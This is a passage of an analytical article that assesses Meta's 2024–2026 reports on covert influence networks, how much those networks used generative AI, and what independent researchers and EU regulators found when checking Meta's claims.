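Meta announced its next takedown the day after the hearing. *Taking Action Against Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Moldova* describes a network of seven Facebook accounts, 23 Pages, one Group and 20 Instagram accounts, run mainly from Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova. The network operated about a dozen invented Russian-language news brands, criticised Moldova's pro-European president, Maia Sandu, and offered people money, food and concert tickets to follow its accounts or paint its brand names on walls. Meta identified AI only in the profile photos.

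About 335,000 accounts followed the network on Instagram, far more than followed any network in the August report. But most of these followers were outside Moldova, and Meta linked the operators to a service that sold fake likes and followers.

Clegg presented Meta's account of the whole year on December 3, four weeks after the US vote. In *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, he wrote that any impact from generative AI had been "modest and limited in scope" and that covert networks had made only incremental gains from it, as Meta had also reported in August. He told reporters that AI had not been effective for getting past Meta's "trip wires", according to Al Jazeera's *Meta says AI had only 'modest' impact on global elections in 2024* (2024). He also warned that the low impact was likely to change.

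His post included three figures:

- Meta had taken down around 20 new covert influence operations during the year.
- AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all the misinformation that fact-checkers rated during the major election periods.
- In the month before the US vote, Meta's image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of Trump, JD Vance, Harris, Tim Walz and Biden.

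The first figure can be checked by adding up the networks Meta reported. Meta described six new networks in May, six in August and five in December. Its *Q4 2024 Adversarial threat report* added three from the last quarter, for a total of 20.

Neither of the other two figures concerns covert networks specifically, so neither can confirm what Agranovich had said about them. The percentage is also based only on misinformation that fact-checkers examined, and it doesn't show how many people saw each item. The refusals come to nearly 20,000 a day, which suggests considerable demand for such pictures. But many of the people asking may have wanted a joke, and the count leaves out images people made with other companies' tools.

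Clegg also raised the opposite problem, that Meta removed too much content. He wrote that its error rates were too high and told reporters that the company "probably overdid it a bit" during the pandemic, as Dang reported for Reuters.

Franklin and Torrey (2024) presented the evidence about covert networks in a separate report, *Q3 2024 Adversarial Threat Report*. Agranovich was not a named author this time. Besides the Moldovan network, the report covered two from India, one from Iran and one from Lebanon. The Lebanese network ran three fictitious Hebrew-language news outlets, one of which often posted videos with AI-generated newsreaders. The Iranian network posed as groups of activist hackers and claimed to have documents stolen from Israeli government agencies. About ten accounts followed it on Instagram.

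Franklin and Torrey wrote that Meta had removed all five before they could build authentic audiences. That is doubtful for one of the Indian networks. About 136,000 accounts followed its two Pages, and Franklin and Torrey gave no reason to think those followers were fake, although they had given one for Moldova. The network's operators posted about Indian elections and political parties and maintained matching false identities on YouTube and X. The followers may not have been an authentic audience, but the published details do not show that.

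### How many Russian networks?

Agranovich told the Canadian committee that Meta had disrupted "more than 40" operations from Russia. The report he co-wrote in August had put the total at 39 since 2017, and Clegg gave the same number in December. Between August and December, the Iranian total rose from 30 to 31 and the Chinese total stayed at 11.

The Moldovan case might explain part of the difference. Meta linked the network to people from both Russia and Moldova but labelled it by where it operated. Counting it as Russian would bring the total to 40, still not "more than 40". Agranovich may have included cases that Meta left out of its published total, or he may have rounded up. The published 39 is the safer figure, and Russia ranks first on either count.

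### The August forecast and what happened

Meta had predicted in August that Russian operations would favour US candidates who opposed aid to Ukraine. The December report only partly supports this. Franklin and Torrey wrote that when Doppelganger took up domestic politics, including before the US election, it consistently aimed to weaken support for Ukraine. They did not say which candidates it helped or attacked, and they described no new Russian network aimed at the United States.

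Doppelganger made little progress on Meta's apps in those weeks. It had largely stopped posting links to its own websites there. From mid-October it instead put text and pictures on Reddit, Pinterest, Tumblr and Medium and tried to advertise those pages on Facebook. Just before the vote, its operators submitted ads that paired a picture of a croissant with political text, then a political picture with text about a croissant, apparently to find out what Meta's filters would accept. Some of their AI-made images showed hands with six or more fingers.

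In October and November, Meta stopped "the vast majority" of the operation's attempts to target Americans before anyone saw them. Neither Clegg nor the report gave the number that got through.

The prediction that website-based operations would persist held up better. When governments and hosting companies disrupted Doppelganger's sites, the operators sometimes replaced them in less than 24 hours. Meta's September 2026 report still had a section on the operation's changing methods.

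Meta's warning about real people working for covert campaigns also proved relevant, although the main example, RT's alleged payments to Tenet, was already under way when Meta issued it. US prosecutors, not Meta, exposed the alleged payments. Clegg's December post covered the ban on RT but did not mention Tenet.

Clegg wrote that fictitious videos about the US election, which US intelligence agencies linked to Russian operations, had been posted on X and Telegram rather than on Meta's apps. Meta labelled the few copies that Americans reposted on its services. This is close to what Agranovich had said in October that Meta wanted, which was to make operators go somewhere else. It counts as a success for Facebook and Instagram, but people on X and Telegram could still see the videos.

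## How independent evidence compares with Meta's claims

Meta made several claims in 2024 that are easy to confuse. Agranovich and his colleagues said that covert networks used AI little or crudely, that AI did not help them escape detection, and that they won few real followers. Clegg called AI's impact on the year's elections modest, which suggested that AI had not changed any result. One of these claims can be true while another is false, since a network could use AI skilfully and still have no audience, or use it badly and go unnoticed for years.

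| Claim | Evidence that could test it | Who holds that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Covert networks used AI little or crudely | What operators asked AI tools to do, and how they used the results | AI companies, for their own tools; the operators |
| AI did not help them escape detection | The networks Meta missed, and how those networks used AI | Nobody in full; outsiders and other companies find some |
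| They won few real followers | Views, and checks on which followers were real people | Meta and the other platforms |
| AI did not change election results | Who saw AI content, and how they would have voted otherwise | Platforms hold the first part; nobody holds the second |

### Meta can count only what it finds

Meta's figures describe the networks it caught, which may differ from the ones it missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 covert networks are active and that 20 of them use AI well enough to hide. If Meta catches 90% of the 80 clumsy networks and 10% of the 20 skilful ones, it removes 72 and two respectively. About 97% of the networks in its reports would be clumsy, although the true share is 80%. Its investigators could also truthfully say that they had detected every network they removed from its behaviour.

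Audience sizes have a similar problem. Meta removes some networks before they can grow, so their small followings are partly a result of the removals. A network that Meta misses has more time to attract followers, and those followers do not appear in any report.

Comparing the networks Meta finds with those outsiders find independently would help estimate how many Meta misses. If outsiders mostly found networks that Meta already knew about, Meta would probably be missing few. Outsiders supplied the first lead for three of the five networks compared earlier, which is not encouraging, but five cases are far too few for an estimate.

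The running totals don't solve the problem either. Between December 2024 and Meta's H2 2026 report, Meta's count of Russian networks rose from 39 to 53, its Iranian count from 31 to 41 and its Chinese count from 11 to 14. The counts may have risen because there were more operations or because Meta became better at finding them.

Goldstein notes that independent researchers know little about how companies discover networks or what their automated filters catch. He still considers Meta's attributions some of the strongest in the field, because the company has data that outsiders cannot collect. So there is good reason to trust Meta about who ran the networks it removed, but much less reason to treat those networks as typical.

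### What the operators did with AI

DiResta's team had found AI-generated accounts replying to people on X, but could not tell whether states or ordinary spammers ran them. In May 2024 OpenAI confirmed that operators linked to Russia, China and Iran were using its models. In one of OpenAI's cases, the intended audience mocked the posts for being AI-made.

OpenAI reported in October 2024 that it had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since the start of the year and had seen no evidence that its models had helped them build viral audiences. This supports Agranovich with data that Meta did not have. But OpenAI sees only its own users, so it would miss an operator who runs a downloadable model on a private computer. It also has a commercial interest in showing that its products do little harm.

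Morgan Wack and colleagues, working outside both companies, published a study in PNAS Nexus in 2025 of a propaganda website with ties to Russia. They compared its output before and after it started using AI to produce articles. With AI, the site published more and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

The operators produced more articles without losing persuasiveness. This fits Meta's description of "incremental productivity" gains, but it makes the gains harder to dismiss. However, the study covers only one website, and the people surveyed might not have chosen to read the articles on their own.

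By 2026, the claim that covert networks used AI "little" was out of date. In May 2024, only two of the six new networks Meta reported may have used AI for much beyond profile photos. In its H2 2026 report, Meta identified generative AI in every network it described, though some uses were still basic.

Some were also no longer crude. One Russian network invented a think tank called the International Burke Institute, supposedly based in Israel, which published an index of how "sovereign" different countries were. Its fictitious analysts and journalists had AI-made photos and biographies, and appeared in videos speaking to the camera. The operators also uploaded papers under invented authors' names to real academic hosting sites. Despite this work, the network had about 200 followers on its Pages and another 200 or so on Instagram.

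### Whether AI helped them hide

Meta says its behavioural methods still work against networks that use AI. As evidence, it cites the networks it removed, which it identified by their behaviour, technical traces and connections between accounts, "signals that are difficult to mask entirely, even with AI".

The Burke Institute case fits this argument poorly. Meta used it as its main example of a network with complete AI-made personas, but found it only after reviewing information from OpenAI. Meta's own methods may have exposed the rest of the network once it had a lead, but the case is better evidence for sharing information between companies than for Meta's ability to find such networks alone.

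Outsiders can test Meta's claims more independently on advertising, because they can search its public ad library. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates platforms, used the library to study political advertising in the EU. In April 2024 it reported that one pro-Russian campaign had reached about 38 million accounts in France and Germany between August 2023 and March 2024. Meta did not identify most of the campaign's ads as political in time.

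In January 2025, AI Forensics, the Finnish company CheckFirst and the research group Reset Tech reported finding more than 8,000 political ads from the Social Design Agency, one of the Russian firms behind Doppelganger. Meta had received about $338,000 for the ads. The EU had imposed sanctions on the agency in July 2023.

These findings are hard to reconcile with simply calling the defences "effective". Meta says its systems quickly detect and block Doppelganger's ads, typically before anyone sees them. That could be true of most attempts even though thousands of ads ran. The counts are evidence against Meta's defences in general, but they don't show that AI helped the ads get through.

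Outside counts are also incomplete, since they include what got through but not what Meta stopped. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) reports that the civic group Funky Citizens found 437 ads with political content on Romanian Facebook pages, although Meta had banned political advertising in the EU. Only 21 had a political label. Without knowing how many ads Meta rejected, nobody can calculate its failure rate. The ads were also not necessarily foreign or covert.

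In August 2026, 19 US lawmakers called Meta's election safeguards inadequate, citing its rollback of fact-checking and growing reliance on AI, according to IANS's *US lawmakers slam Meta’s election safeguards* (2026). Fewer fact-checks could leave more deepfakes unchallenged without making covert networks harder to find.

### Followers in 2024 and 2026

DiResta's point about STOIC, that posts have little effect unless real people pass them on, applied to most of the foreign networks Meta described in 2024. Exceptions included the Indian network whose two Pages had about 136,000 followers.

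In March 2026, Agranovich briefed reporters about an Iranian network aimed mainly at Americans. It started on X in 2024 and expanded to Facebook and Instagram in the summer of 2025. Its operators posed as journalists, commentators and ordinary people, including a political scientist and a cartoonist, and gave each persona several AI-made profile photos.

According to The Record's *Iranian influence operation using fake personas to deceive US Instagram users disrupted* (2026), Agranovich said such operations "often try to build credibility first" before they introduce political messages. Meta removed about 300 accounts and Pages. Around 41,000 accounts followed the Instagram personas, but real users barely engaged with them. His quoted remarks did not revisit his 2024 assessment of AI.

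A second Iranian network did better, with about 79,400 accounts following it on Instagram. It had only four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts. Its operators claimed to be activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Atlanta and San Diego. They ran meme accounts with anti-Republican posts and messages about immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and used AI to make some of the content.

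That is nearly 40 times STOIC's Instagram following, though STOIC had one more Instagram account. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* reported that Meta considered the network's reach "moderate" and its engagement "meaningful but limited". The operators also wrote privately to prominent politicians and news organisations to propose working together, but nobody accepted.

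The case is stronger evidence that the 2024 verdict is out of date than that it was wrong at the time. It shows that a small covert network using AI can attract an audience that most of the 2024 networks did not have. But memes spread well without AI, and Meta has not published a comparison of the AI-made posts with the others, so AI may have had little to do with the network's growth. Meta's account also leaves out when the operation began. The start date matters because gaining 79,400 followers in two months would raise more concern about AI, whereas taking two years would raise more concern about how long the network went undetected.

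Another operation in the H2 2026 report had a larger following and a clearer method. Freelancers in France and Spain, probably working for Russian clients, ran Pages aimed at France and several African countries. Meta found that they first advertised patriotic but non-political material to attract real people, then added political posts without paying to promote them, which also helped them avoid the rules on political advertising.

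About 184,200 accounts followed the network's Pages and 5,400 followed it on Instagram. The network spent roughly $21,400 on ads, or about 11 cents per follower, a tenth of what the Ukrainian European Front spent in 2024. This rough comparison suggests that a good distribution plan can matter more than better AI.

### Effects on election results

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases of AI use in WIRED magazine's database of 2024 elections. They asked whether each was meant to deceive and, if so, what it would have cost to make something similar without AI.

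They found no deceptive intent in 39 cases, which included satire, chatbots' mistakes and a candidate with laryngitis who openly used a copy of his own voice. For the other 39, which were deceptive, they estimated that hiring an editor, actor or voice impersonator would have cost at most a few hundred dollars. They also cite the News Literacy Project's collection of misinformation about the US election, which contained seven times as many "cheap fakes" (made with ordinary editing or misleading clips) as AI-generated items.

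The argument is persuasive for single videos and recordings. A state can easily afford a few hundred dollars, and an impersonator could have recorded the fake Biden phone call. The argument is weaker for operations that need thousands of different comments or articles, where the savings add up. Such text is also less likely to enter a database of notable AI fakes. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may be missing many entries. A similar list from the German Marshall Fund had 133 entries, though it started in September 2023.

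Their broader explanation is that people look for material that fits what they already believe, so extra misinformation competes for the attention of the same partisans and persuades few others. CETaS, the security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, reached a similar view of 2024. It said misleading AI content had no meaningful effect on election results because there was little of it compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and because viewers often already agreed with it.

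CETaS found no evidence that AI disinformation measurably changed election results in places including Britain, the EU, Taiwan and India. In the United States, it found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate" volumes of viral AI disinformation, as quoted in *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, a summary of the centre's work by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. CETaS concluded that such content had inflamed debate there, but that its effect on the result was unproven.

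Researchers quoted in PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* drew much the same distinction. Bruce Schneier, who teaches public policy at Harvard, said AI had not driven the false stories about migrants eating pets or about federal hurricane relief. But another researcher, Schiff, thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring partisan hostility and cementing misleading ideas about candidates.

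None of this evidence directly measures how AI fakes affected votes. To do that, researchers would need to know who saw a fake and compare them with a similar group who did not. It is therefore fair to say that there is no evidence AI changed the result in 2024, but the data cannot establish that it didn't. The conclusion may not hold for later elections. In a follow-up on 2025, CETaS described attempts to use AI to reduce turnout, more sophisticated disinformation that was harder to debunk, and efforts to plant false material in chatbots' answers.

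### What outsiders can still check

Meta's claims became harder to check independently during the 2024 campaign. On August 14, the day before Agranovich's second briefing, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to track how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open to approved academic and non-profit researchers but not to most news organisations.

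The European Commission objected to the loss of CrowdTangle before it happened because it was concerned that Facebook and Instagram would have no effective election-monitoring tool (heise online, *EU Commission initiates proceedings against Facebook and Instagram*). In April 2024, it opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to EUbusiness, the Commission suspected Meta of failing to assess and reduce the risks its services posed to civic debate and elections.

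The case has since moved furthest on other points:

- In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not given researchers adequate access to public data, as it announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025).
- On November 30, 2026 it made Meta's promises on reporting illegal content and handling complaints legally binding, under the title *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.
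- Three days later it preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

The Commission thinks Meta lacked adequate measures to detect fake accounts that post large numbers of scam ads, often automatically. This finding has some bearing on Agranovich's work because detecting fake accounts is also central to Meta's case against covert networks. But scammers and political operators behave differently, and Meta can still contest the finding. None of these steps settles whether Meta handled foreign interference properly in 2024.

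Researchers also seem to have lost some of their early access to Meta's cases. Before removing a network, Meta used to share information about it with groups such as DFRLab, Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory. Goldstein judged in December 2024, from the small number of recent outside reports, that this sharing had slowed. Without early access, researchers find it much harder to study how accounts behaved, because Meta has already taken them down.

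Meta's own reports became less frequent as well. It published its last quarterly report in May 2025 and announced in August that the format would change. The next report came in December and covered the second and third quarters together, and another followed in March 2026. Meta lists both as semiannual. The newer reports devote more space to scams, cartels and other threats. They still give account and follower numbers for individual covert networks, so the change delayed the information outsiders receive more than it reduced the detail.

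The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts, may provide a different kind of check. In *Potential State-Backed Influence Campaigns Under Scrutiny in Iran Case* (2026), it announced that it would examine two posts supporting Iranian government security forces and how Meta deals with content that might come from a state operation. This could test Meta's judgement in particular cases, but two posts cannot show how many networks Meta misses. A CETaS proposal described in *Lessons Learned* (Stockwell, 2025) would come closer to providing the evidence needed for that, by requiring platforms to give researchers specific data on harmful disinformation campaigns.

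### The 2026 midterms

Less than two weeks before the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, Bond (2026) reported in *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* that researchers saw Kremlin-backed groups returning to tactics they had used in earlier elections to spread distrust.

Meta may have had less help in finding foreign interference. In *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, DiMolfetta (2026) cited sources who said that cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry had weakened, while AI had made deceptive messages cheaper to produce and spread. Agranovich had told the Canadian committee two years earlier that information from governments was the help he most wanted. In *Foreign Threats to U.S. Elections Are Maturing Faster Than the Defenses*, O'Neill (2026) doubted that the US system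 could adapt as quickly as its adversaries.

Meta's H2 2026 report covers mainly the first half of the year, so it cannot show how the company's defences performed in the final weeks. Its American cases include the Iranian meme accounts and a campaign that ANO Dialog, a Russian state-linked organisation, ran together with a Russian public relations firm. They paid websites to publish flattering articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential representative, and promoted genuine Reuters and Politico stories about him. At the same time, they ran surveys asking whether Americans viewed him positively.
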